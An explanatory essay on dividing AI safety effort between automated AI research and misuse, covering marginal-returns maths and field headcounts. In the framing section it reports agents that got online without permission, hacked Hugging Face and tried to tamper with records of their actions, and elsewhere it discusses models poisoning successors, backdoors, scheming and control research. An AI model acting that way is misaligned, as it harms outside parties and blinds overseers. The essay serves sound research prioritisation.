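# Neglectedness and diminishing returns in dividing AI safety effort between automated AI research and misuse

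## What is being compared, and why did the question arise?

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes research on how to train and monitor AI models, policy work on how governments should regulate AI developers, and defences such as filters that stop a chatbot from answering dangerous requests. Only about a thousand people in the field focus on the most severe risks, so it matters a good deal which problems they choose.

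AI systems had started to do AI research themselves, and between 2024 and 2026 much AI safety work turned towards this problem. One reason people gave was that governments, biosecurity bodies and companies' trust-and-safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product) were already working on criminals and terrorists who might use AI, while almost nobody was working on the risks of automated research. This argument is about where one more person or dollar does the most good, so it could be true even if automated research were the smaller danger. The next researcher may do more good by working on a moderate risk that nobody has studied than on a very large one that many people already work on.

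### Three groups of risk

Research automation means AI systems doing a growing share of AI research and development (R&D). Suppose a company lets AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, do most of the work of training its next model. If those agents have picked up a goal that nobody intended, they could build it into the new model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe this as agents "poisoning" the development of the next generation. They add that staff might miss it because people who take less part in the research lose opportunities to notice problems and, in time, the expertise to fix them.

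Misuse means people using AI to cause serious harm, usually people outside the company that built the system. The standard example is a terrorist group that uses a model to help design a virus. Biology is worrying because AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, as Chan and colleagues note, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

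Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes institutions, markets and the balance of power, without any single system failing or any single user attacking. For example, rulers now need the cooperation of many officials, police officers and soldiers, any of whom may refuse an order. If governments give those jobs to AI systems, perhaps just to save money, anyone who later wants to seize power will need the consent of far fewer people. Structural risk usually also includes concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to gain control over others that existing checks cannot undo. This fits the definition awkwardly because it requires a particular person or group to seize power.

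### Where the borders blur

That is one of several cases where the sorting fails. Chan and colleagues treat faster AI research as a source of the other dangers, because it would bring biological attacks, cyberattacks and labour market upheaval sooner and could weaken checks on power. Someone who finds a way to supervise automated research may therefore also reduce misuse, even without intending to.

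In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Misalignment is a large part of the worry about automated AI research, so the proposal bears on any comparison between that research and misuse. Ngo argued that the distinction made sense while AI was a tool. Once AI systems act as agents, in his view, misusing one means telling it to do something harmful by itself, and after that instruction the case looks the same as one in which the AI chose the harmful course.

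Ngo supported this with pairs of technical problems:

- Watching what an AI system does takes much the same infrastructure as watching what its users do.
- An AI that behaves well until some change in circumstances flips its behaviour is hard to detect for the same reasons as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in a model.
- One AI slipping another a message that makes it misbehave is close to a jailbreak, in which a human user words a request so as to get past a model's safety training.

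The other half of the case concerned policy, where Ngo thought the usual labels hid the more important difference, which is who is acting. Releasing powerful models for anyone to download looks reckless to someone worried about terrorists using biological weapons. But militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have its AI whether or not companies release theirs, so someone worried about states might favour open release to help the defenders. Ngo proposed replacing the usual labels with the "misaligned coalition", meaning any group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. On this view, it doesn't matter for most purposes whether the humans or the AIs are in charge of the group, and its size is more important.

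Ngo offered the talk, which lasted about five minutes, as a provocation. Its technical pairs are analogies, and it did not test whether a tool built for one problem works on the other. The overlap looks convincing for monitoring but poor for physical defences, since a stockpile of vaccines does nothing about a model that corrupts its successor. Still, an incident in 2026 fits Ngo's description fairly well. Chan and colleagues recount how OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work separately on tests of hacking skill. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models for developers) and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. For Hugging Face this was a cyberattack, though it was not misuse in the ordinary sense, because no person had set out to attack the company.

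The three headings are still usable for asking where effort goes, though a researcher listed under one may be lowering the risk under another.

### How AI research could feed on itself

An intelligence explosion is a large AI-driven speed-up of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which can then do more research and do it faster. Chan and colleagues concentrate on improvements in software because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company will have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers, compared with the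 thousands of human researchers such companies employ now.

Several things could slow the loop. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs take months no matter how capable the researchers are. Chan and colleagues think the evidence, which they call preliminary and sometimes mixed, suggests that the loop could overcome these obstacles. Estimates based on past AI progress imply that, if no other bottleneck appeared, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks. This projection depends heavily on the assumption about bottlenecks, and the available data on whether computing power would be one are mixed.

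The speed matters for how effort is divided because laws, safeguards and research programmes take years to build. Work that starts only when the explosion is visible would mostly come too late.

### The figures from inside the companies

This worry was theoretical until recently. It became pressing because of data from AI companies, above all Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Chan and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's figures. AI's share of the code that the company approved for use rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of the company's R&D work that AI did by itself, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

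The second number is more striking but less reliable. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 types. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The 26% is the share of work that Claude "led" under human supervision. None of the measured work reached full autonomy, though AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

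The code figure needs care for a different reason. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. People also still chose the goals. In one experiment in automated research, from April 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents work on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. Humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

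OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, whereas before June agents had done less work than humans. But the agents still relied on people, who had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

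Hours and lines of code are inputs, though, and a company could increase both without its models improving any faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models around twice as fast as a year before, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, and its best guess was that AI itself was responsible. It also warned that the speed-up might be confined to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

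Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that to double the pace of AI progress, AI would have to speed up researchers by perhaps ten times, because progress depends on computing power as well as research labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. It is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report.

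### Two arguments about the next researcher

The case for moving into research automation rested on neglectedness, which means how little effort a problem receives compared with other problems. Many people were already working on the same misuse threats, whereas an additional researcher on automated AI research might be the first to study some important part of it. According to this neglectedness argument, the additional researcher would therefore do more good on research automation.

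The crowding argument supports the opposite conclusion. An agenda is a set of research questions and methods that a group of researchers shares. When a field of about a thousand people moves into one agenda, newcomers soon find that others have taken the best projects, so further work there quickly loses value. A topic that was neglected in 2024 could have too many researchers by 2026 if the field rushed into it.

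Both arguments assume that extra effort on a problem achieves less as more effort goes into it. One applies this to misuse and the other to research automation, and both could be right at different dates. They disagree about how much work each problem had already attracted and how fast the value of more work falls.

The suspicion that the field had its balance wrong predates the 2026 figures. Around the end of February 2024, Benjamin Todd, a writer on careers that do good, held more than 25 one-to-one conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers, about gaps in work on catastrophic risks. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024) summarised them that May. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and time do the most good.) Todd thought it plausible that the community working on AI risk was somewhat too focused on misalignment,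 at the expense of misuse and concentration of power.

This seems inconsistent with the neglectedness argument, in which misuse is the crowded problem. Most likely, people were counting different things. Todd's contacts were thinking of one community, while the neglectedness argument covers everybody, including governments and company abuse teams. Misalignment is also a broader subject than research automation, so plenty of people could have been working on the first and very few on the second. The summary is weak evidence anyway, because the contacts are anonymous, Todd chose them as people worth listening to, and they spoke when AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code.

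Funders, research groups, AI companies and governments all make these choices. According to Todd's notes, philanthropic money for this work had become even more concentrated in a single foundation, Open Philanthropy, so its opinion about what is neglected could move much of the field. Among research groups, Rethink Priorities was starting a think tank on AI policy. AI companies decide how many staff and how much computing power go to safety, and they control most of the data outsiders would need to study research automation. Governments can do things that nobody else can. Chan and colleagues want them to consider requiring companies to report on automated R&D and funding medical countermeasures against AI-enabled biological threats, which would put public money into both automated research and misuse.

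The question also arises for individuals deciding what to work on. Todd wrote in 2024 that effort across the field seemed better distributed than before and neglected gaps were harder to spot, so people should give more weight to their own motivation when choosing.

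## How does marginal-returns reasoning turn neglect into a reason for priority?

The marginal return on a problem is the good done by the next unit of effort, such as one more researcher working for a year. It can be much lower than the average return because people who come to a problem early tend to take the best opportunities and leave the rest to latecomers. Economists call this diminishing returns.

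Childhood vaccination is a clear example of diminishing returns. The careers charity 80,000 Hours cites an estimate in *How to choose which world problem to focus on* that vaccinating more children in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have cost roughly $300 (in 2025 dollars) per life saved. Today's cheapest life-saving programmes cost around $3,000 per life. Individual donors no longer have an obvious way to fund childhood vaccines, because large organisations such as Gavi have taken most of those opportunities.

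### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed a method for choosing causes on this basis around 2013, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. He developed it for GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, Karnofsky (2014) compared policy areas by importance, tractability (the prospects of winning a change) and crowdedness. He meant the comparison to be rough, and thought his team could tell an enormously important area from a fairly important one but little more. He also noted that an area might have plenty of academic research but hardly any think-tank work, so "crowded" had no single meaning.

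The version with numbers came from Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford, in late 2014. 80,000 Hours adopted it, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains how to use it. Its three factors are:

- Importance: the good done for each percent of the problem that people solve.
- Tractability: the percentage of the problem that they solve for each percent by which effort grows.
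- Neglectedness: the percentage by which one extra person increases effort.

When the three are multiplied, the middle terms cancel:

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % more effort) × (% more effort / extra person) = good done / extra person

Suppose that fully solving a problem would do 1,000 units of good, and that 1% more effort solves 0.1% of it. If 50 people work on it, one more person adds 2% to the effort, solves 0.2% of the problem and does 2 units of good. If 500 people work on it, one more person adds 0.2% to the effort and does 0.2 units of good, a tenth as much.

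But the tenfold drop in this example depends on the assumption that 1% more effort solves the same 0.1% of the problem with 500 people as with 50. This is equivalent to assuming logarithmic returns, in which every doubling of effort achieves the same amount. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the multiplication holds for any problem, because the terms have to cancel, so it doesn't show how returns behave.

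### Where logarithmic returns come from

Cotton-Barratt derives them from ignorance. Suppose a problem has a difficulty D, so that D researcher-years of work solve it completely and anything less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. One way to express this is to treat D as equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. On such a scale the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as the distance from 10,000 to 100,000. The chance of success by the time people have put in z researcher-years is then the share of the scale they have covered:

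P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Let x be 10 researcher-years and y be 100,000. The range covers four factors of ten, and a doubling covers about 0.301 of one factor, so each doubling adds 0.301/4, or about 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success. This is as true of going from 100 to 200 researcher-years as of going from 10,000 to 20,000, although the second step costs a hundred times as much. The value of a single extra researcher-year is the slope of the curve:

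P′(z) = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

With these numbers ln(y/x) is about 9.2. One more researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points after 100 researcher-years and 0.011 after 1,000.

Those chances apply before anyone has started. If people have already put in 1,000 researcher-years and failed, D must be above 1,000, and the remaining possibilities all become more likely. The slope becomes 1/(z × ln(y/z)), or about 0.14 percentage points after 100 failed researcher-years and 0.022 after 1,000. Ten times as much past effort now cuts the return by a factor of 6.7 instead of 10, so the penalty for crowding is a bit milder than the simple rule implies. Cotton-Barratt also considers a starting point with no upper limit on difficulty, which leads to a Pareto distribution (one with a long tail of very hard cases). The return after failure is then exactly inversely proportional to past effort.

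The argument so far covers a single all-or-nothing problem, but most fields contain many problems. Cotton-Barratt extends it to a field with about the same number of problems at each level of difficulty, where each level is ten times as hard as the one before and the hard problems are no more valuable than the easy ones. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each level takes ten times as much effort as the last and does the same amount of good, so the total benefit again grows roughly with the logarithm of effort.

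Returns diminish even when researchers don't know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, in which people worked on all of them at once. When total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, the marginal return fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, whereas exactly logarithmic returns would have reduced it to a fifth. The logarithmic fit was worse later, when few problems remained. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the marginal return fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.

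Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, finds some support for logarithmic returns outside the model, in data on drug approvals, on how costs fall with experience and on historical progress in research. 80,000 Hours also considers the logarithmic shape the most plausible, but accepts that returns might fall faster or slightly slower, and might even rise while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. That exception complicates the case for research automation, which started from the claim that almost nobody worked on it, because going from five people to ten might have been worth more than going from none to five.

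### Which effort counts

R in these formulas could measure this year's effort or all effort to date. Malaria nets last about two years, so R for nets should count spending within that period, but R for a malaria vaccine should count everything spent since the search began. Research on how to supervise automated AI research is mostly like the vaccine, while a company's abuse team is more like the nets because it has to block attackers again every year.

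Current headcounts can be a poor guide to past effort when one field is much younger than another. A field whose yearly effort has doubled every year has accumulated the equivalent of two years' work at its current size. One that has grown by 5% a year has accumulated about 21 years' worth. Two such fields could employ the same number of people today and differ about tenfold in past effort.

Yearly effort is still the better measure when others will carry on with the research whatever happens, because an extra dollar then mostly brings the solution forward. (Effort expected later matters for the same reason.) Cotton-Barratt gives nuclear fusion as an example, with guessed figures: $5 billion of spending a year, $1,000 billion of benefit a year from success, and a 50% chance of getting there by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. The benefit per extra dollar is

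1,000 × 0.5 / (5 × ln 100) ≈ $22

This has the same structure as the three-factor framework. The $1,000 billion is importance, dividing by 5 accounts for neglectedness, and 0.5/ln 100 is tractability. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, had not set out to reproduce the framework and took the match as some evidence that the framework was robust. That seems fair, although the match depends on the initial assumption about difficulty.

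### The best split between problems

Let V be the value of solving the whole of a problem and k its tractability, so that 1% more effort solves k% of it. With logarithmic returns, the total good from working on two problems is a constant plus

V₁k₁ ln R₁ + V₂k₂ ln R₂

The next researcher adds V₁k₁/R₁ on one problem and V₂k₂/R₂ on the other. While these differ, moving somebody from the lower to the higher increases the total. The gains stop when the two are equal, which happens when

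R₁ / R₂ = V₁k₁ / V₂k₂

So each problem should get effort in proportion to its importance times its tractability. If that product is three times as large for one problem, the best split of 1,000 researchers is 750 and 250. If the actual split is 900 and 100, the next researcher would do three times as much good on the smaller problem as on the larger one. With 500 on each, the next researcher would do more good on the larger problem, even though the two are equally neglected.

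People who argue from neglectedness often skip this step. A problem is neglected in the relevant sense when it gets less effort than it should, and a large or easy problem should have many people working on it. Showing that many more people worked on misuse than on research automation therefore doesn't establish that research automation should get priority, unless the two are about equally important and tractable.

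Funders use the same condition in practice. According to Open Philanthropy's *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024), two key frameworks were behind its global health and wellbeing grants. One was equalising marginal returns, and the other was importance, neglectedness and tractability.

### If returns are not logarithmic

A more general formula allows returns to fall at other speeds:

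marginal return = V × k × R^(−η)

V is again the good done by solving the whole problem, and R is the effort already made. The exponent η (eta) sets how quickly returns fall as effort grows. The constant k is the share of the problem that a unit of effort would solve when R equals one unit, and it equals the tractability above when η = 1. The exponent η accounts for everything that makes crowded problems less rewarding, including duplication among researchers.

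| η | Return on the less crowded of two otherwise identical problems, if the other has ten times the effort | Best split of 1,000 researchers if one problem has three times the V × k |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 32 times as high | 675 and 325 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 10 times as high | 750 and 250 |
| 0.5 | about 3.2 times as high | 900 and 100 |
| 0 (constant returns) | the same | 1,000 and 0 |

How much neglect matters therefore depends heavily on η. Suppose misuse had ten times the effort of research automation. With η = 1, the next person should choose misuse only if its importance and tractability combined were more than ten times as great. With η = 0.5, a little over three times would be enough, and many people would accept a difference of that size on fairly weak evidence. Cotton-Barratt's arguments make values near 1 reasonable for a broad field, but they don't establish a value for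 any particular problem.

Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with leverage, which the EA Forum describes as a factor for how the work already under way changes the cost-effectiveness of more work. Leverage covers problems with constant or rising returns, where the usual framework goes wrong. But it is harder to estimate than neglectedness, because it requires some knowledge of the shape of the returns curve and not just a count of researchers.

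Returns can also rise as more is invested. Donny Feng argues that many areas follow an S-shaped curve, with little progress at first, then rapid progress, then a plateau. Solar power is one of Feng's examples. It is hardly neglected, since investment in renewables, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025. Yet more deployment still lowers costs and encourages grid storage, which makes additional panels more useful. Feng thinks standards such as AI safety laws work similarly, because each becomes more effective as more places adopt it.

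80,000 Hours replies that rising returns are more common inside organisations than across whole problem areas. This argument is persuasive for research, where people can usually start with the easiest questions, but less so for a reporting rule on automated AI research, which might achieve very little until most leading companies have to follow it.

### How much tractability can vary

Even with logarithmic returns, someone could object that the neglected problem is much harder. But a popular rule of thumb holds that most problems worth considering lie within a hundredfold range of tractability, which limits how much greater difficulty can offset neglect.

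The reasoning assumes that doubling the effort on a typical problem solves 10% of it. On a problem ten times less tractable, a doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort. With that much more effort, humanity could probably make better progress on most problems that can be solved at all. On a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, a single doubling would solve it completely, and such opportunities are rare. These limits suggest that the tractability of most problems falls within a hundredfold range.

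Effort varies far more than this. 80,000 Hours puts yearly spending at about $300 billion on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, a more than three-thousandfold difference. If tractability varies by a hundredfold at most, it can't cancel a gap of that size, though it could easily cancel a tenfold one. The rule therefore gives little support to the neglectedness argument unless misuse received at least a hundred times as much effort as research automation.

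The rule also has exceptions. Some goals are impossible, and for others nobody has a plan. Teleportation, for example, is extremely neglected but still a poor research topic for a physicist. In other cases, the amount of work needed is roughly known. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have been enough to vaccinate billions of people.

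If applied carelessly, the rule can make an unchanged project look better. Suppose a plan would vaccinate 100 people, and someone redefines the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The problem's importance rises about a thousandfold, and existing effort hardly changes. If the rule limits the fall in tractability to a hundredfold, the plan looks ten times better, although the money still goes to the same 100 people. This mistake is easy to make with "preparing for an intelligence explosion", since it can include almost anything that might go wrong afterwards.

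### Objections to using neglect at all

Some critics would drop neglectedness altogether. One objection is that the three factors reduce to good done per extra person once their shared terms cancel, so we could estimate that directly. This is right where a direct estimate is possible. GiveWell can estimate what a malaria charity achieves per dollar without adding up everything the world spends on malaria. But for risks that have not yet happened, people usually find it easier to guess how bad the problem is, count who works on it and ask what doubling that number might achieve than to guess the effect of one more researcher.

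A more serious objection is that returns don't diminish on work that is useful only when complete, such as developing a vaccine. If the vaccine takes 1,000 researcher-years to finish, the first year is worth exactly as much as the last. But this assumes that people know the total. Cotton-Barratt's derivation covers this kind of problem, with no reward before the threshold, and returns still fall in expectation because nobody knows where the threshold is. The objection holds when the total is roughly known. In that case, the next person is most useful on an almost finished project, and neglect is a reason to work on something else.

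Critics also point out that a count of people or dollars doesn't show how quickly returns diminish. Returns might fall slowly in a huge field like climate change, which has far more to do than a campaign against a single parasite. The framework already accounts for part of this objection. Ten copies of a problem, with ten times the effort between them, have ten times the importance, so V × k/R is the same as for one copy. The rest of the objection is correct, and the best response is to try several values of η and check whether the conclusion holds.

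Returns might also diminish slowly because people choose projects badly. If workers in a crowded field have overlooked the best projects, a newcomer with better judgement could still find them. But even people who choose at random will use up good projects over time, so crowding still lowers the newcomer's prospects, though by less than if people chose well.

The strongest objection is that neglect is weak evidence. An hour spent examining the actual projects on offer may be more informative than a headcount, and individual fit can outweigh both. 80,000 Hours, which did the most to popularise the framework, largely concedes this. Its scoring system allows up to a hundredfold bonus for personal fit. It also treats a gap of three points or less between two problems as a close call, and two points stand for a factor of ten, so a tenfold difference in effort, with everything else equal, is still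 a close call. According to its *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving has also come to give importance significantly more weight than the other factors over the past decade.

Neglect is better used for deciding where to look first. Even then, it matters why others have stayed away, because they may have had good reasons. Ageing research gets little money partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. The neglect of research automation is less of a warning sign, because the topic was new and few people had much reason to study it. But there was also less to study, which would have made early work harder.

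### Two ways to miscount

Even if the reasoning is sound, its inputs can easily be wrong. A common error is to define a problem broadly when judging its importance but narrowly when counting the effort devoted to it. If the importance of research automation includes the biological attacks, cyberattacks and seizures of power it might hasten, the effort should include some of the work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the abuse of power. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 50 people work explicitly on automated research and another 450 work on the other parts of the broad problem. If returns are logarithmic, using the broad importance with the narrow count would overstate the marginal return tenfold.

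The same mistake can distort the count of misuse work in the opposite direction. A company's abuse team may spend most of its hours on spam and fraud. Those hours belong in the total only if the problem being assessed includes spam and fraud, and not if it is limited to catastrophic misuse. The simplest safeguard is to decide which work to count before asking how much good that kind of work could do.

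The other error is to ignore indirect effort, meaning work that people do for a different reason but that reduces the risk anyway. Much of the progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research, as 80,000 Hours notes, and not from the few institutes devoted to ageing. Counting every biomedical researcher in full would be just as wrong as leaving them all out. The solution is to count effective effort, which weights each part of the total by how much it reduces the risk in question:

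E = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

Each R is the amount of one kind of effort, and its weight w is the value of a unit of that effort relative to a unit of dedicated work.

The weights are hard to choose and matter a lot. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay from 2020, estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. It counted only the share whose work seemed relevant to controlling advanced AI and gave that work a weight of 0.2. Academia's estimated contribution was still about as large as that of the dedicated field, which then had perhaps a hundred researchers. One commenter disagreed and thought the dedicated researchers did something like 70% of the valuable work.

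In a hypothetical field with 100 dedicated researchers and 900 academics doing relevant work, counting each academic as 0.2 of a dedicated researcher gives an effective effort of 280. For the dedicated researchers to account for 70% of the total, that weight would have to be about 0.05, which would reduce effective effort to 143. The marginal return would differ by a factor of about two between these cases, even though the headcount is the same.

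80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and lowers tractability to account for the rest. Done consistently, this gives the same answer as counting all effort. With 100 direct workers and an effective total of 280, 1% more direct effort raises the total by only 0.36%, so tractability should be 0.36 times as high. Dividing this lower tractability by 100 gives the same result as dividing the original by 280. Making the correction twice, or for only one of the two problems, could distort the comparison.

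Most problems get some indirect help, so counting it changes a ranking only when one problem gets proportionally more. The same amount of help makes the most difference in small fields. If neighbouring work is worth 100 dedicated researchers, it multiplies the effective effort of a 20-person field by six but adds only 5% to a field of 2,000. Counting only dedicated people therefore often makes a very small field look more neglected than it is.

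## How much effort went into risks from automated AI research between 2024 and 2026?

The published headcounts cover AI safety as a whole, so an estimate for risks from automated AI research has to start with the total and narrow it down. Even that total is uncertain by a factor of about two.

### The size of the field

In September 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated that there were about 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and 489 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese found organisations through Google and an AI research tool, checked each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and then made an intuitive guess at how many people there worked on safety. The technical list had 68 active organisations and the non-technical list had 45.

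Most critics thought the count was too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, pointed out that it covers only people at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. It omits many Chinese groups, including some that use "AI safety" in their branding, and academics who do safety research in ordinary computer science departments. The researcher put the center's technical staff at 18 FTEs, whereas McAleese had listed 10. McAleese accepted the main point and agreed that the figure was only a proxy for the size of the field.

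McAleese's count probably misses more people at the companies. It lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and includes only teams that worked full time on safety or on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five leading AI companies, and under 1% at one of them. These upper limits would allow for many more people than McAleese counted. Five percent of a company with 3,000 employees, roughly OpenAI's size in 2025, would be 150 people.

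Some errors made the count too high. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work, and McAleese had entered one organisation twice. These errors are small compared with the omissions. Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for earlier years had consistently risen since a previous count in 2022, and inferred that the true number was probably 1.5 to 2 times as high, which would mean 930 to 1,240 technical FTEs.

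80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives a similar figure of "probably around 1,000" people working on alignment and control, meaning research on making AI systems behave as intended and on limiting the damage if they don't. Its footnote cites McAleese, so the figure is not independent confirmation. It also describes everyone counted as working on alignment and control, although nearly half the people in McAleese's total work in policy, governance and advocacy.

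The field has grown since then, though it is hard to say how fast. McAleese counted about 400 FTEs in 2022, and the total was 1,109 by September 2025, but part of the increase came from finding more organisations. McAleese also fitted a curve to the technical data, which gave growth of 21% a year. That is probably too low, because the method assumed that every organisation had its current number of staff from the day it was founded. The Shallow Review estimates growth of around 20% a year on its *Methodology* page. At that rate, the total would have reached about 1,400 FTEs by December 2026.

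### The people who study research automation directly

A narrow estimate counts only people who measure, forecast or work on governing research automation. METR tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks, including research tasks. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, studies intelligence explosions and what might follow them. The AI Futures Project writes forecasts of AI progress in which automated research is central. Three other organisations do some relevant work alongside much other work: the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. AI companies also have staff who test whether new models can do AI research.

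The table below applies guessed shares to McAleese's staff numbers. The row for the companies is entirely a guess, based on the assumption that a few people work on this at each of several firms.

| Group | Staff in 2025 | Assumed share on research automation | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 31 | 50–100% | 16–31 |
| Forethought | 8 | 50–100% | 4–8 |
| AI Futures Project | 5 | 60–100% | 3–5 |
| GovAI | 40 | 5–15% | 2–6 |
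| Epoch AI | 20 | 10–25% | 2–5 |
| CSET | 20 | 5–15% | 1–3 |
| Company evaluation teams | unknown | – | 5–20 |
| Total | | | 33–78 |

Perhaps 30 to 80 people worked directly on risks from automated AI research in 2025, with a central estimate of about 50. METR accounts for 40 to 50% of these people, so the estimate depends heavily on whether measuring the general abilities of AI agents counts as work on these risks.

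The estimate leaves out government testers. The UK's AI Security Institute had about 75 FTEs on McAleese's lists, and counting a tenth of them would add seven or eight. The estimate also leaves out people on short fellowships, who matter in a group this small. Joe Kwon, for instance, co-wrote two 2026 papers on the subject during fellowships at GovAI.

### Adding work on oversight and alignment

Many more people study AI systems that might hide their abilities, deceive their developers or sabotage the developers' work. These researchers may not think of research automation as their subject, but their results would be useful for it because an AI agent that does a company's research has unusually good opportunities to do all three.

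The Shallow Review is the best source for the size of these groups. Its team gathered more than 3,000 links to papers and posts, most from the year to November 2025, and used language models to pre-sort them. The team then reviewed the results by hand and sorted the roughly 800 it kept into about 70 agendas. It asked ten friends in the field to read the draft, then invited 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

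The review is still only a rough guide, because Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. It also leaves out misuse and policy, so it can't provide the misuse side of the comparison.

These are the agendas that seem most relevant to supervising automated researchers:

| Agenda | FTEs | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the reasoning that models write out | 10–100 | 17 |
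| Testing whether models scheme against their developers | 30–60 | 7 |
| AI control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Testing whether models hide their abilities | 10–50 | 9 |
| Using weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 | 4 |
| AIs supervising the improvement of other AIs | 1–10 | 8 |
| Total | 58–290 | 67 |

The last agenda comes closest to research automation by name. Citing its 1 to 10 FTEs as evidence of extreme neglect would be misleading, because the agenda covers one technical approach and METR alone was at least three times as large.

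The table omits two relevant kinds of evaluation. Tests of how well AI agents work by themselves had 10 to 50 FTEs, but many of those people work at METR and are already counted in the narrow estimate. Tests of models' general capabilities had more than 100 FTEs, but most of that work had little to do with AI research.

Adding the two totals gives a broad estimate of about 90 to 370 FTEs. The top of this range is probably too high because the same person can appear under several agendas. A middle value is about 180, which includes the 50 people in the narrow estimate and 130 others. Even this could be too high, since McAleese's list has only 11 FTEs at organisations in the AI control category. However, McAleese put each organisation in a single category, so anyone studying control at Anthropic or Google DeepMind was counted under another category.

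The estimate could also be much higher. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, mostly in company teams that adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. These teams are trying to make a useful product, but the same models are also used for the company's research. If an hour of their work reduced the risk a tenth as much as an hour of dedicated work, they would add the equivalent of 50 dedicated FTEs, as many as the entire narrow group.

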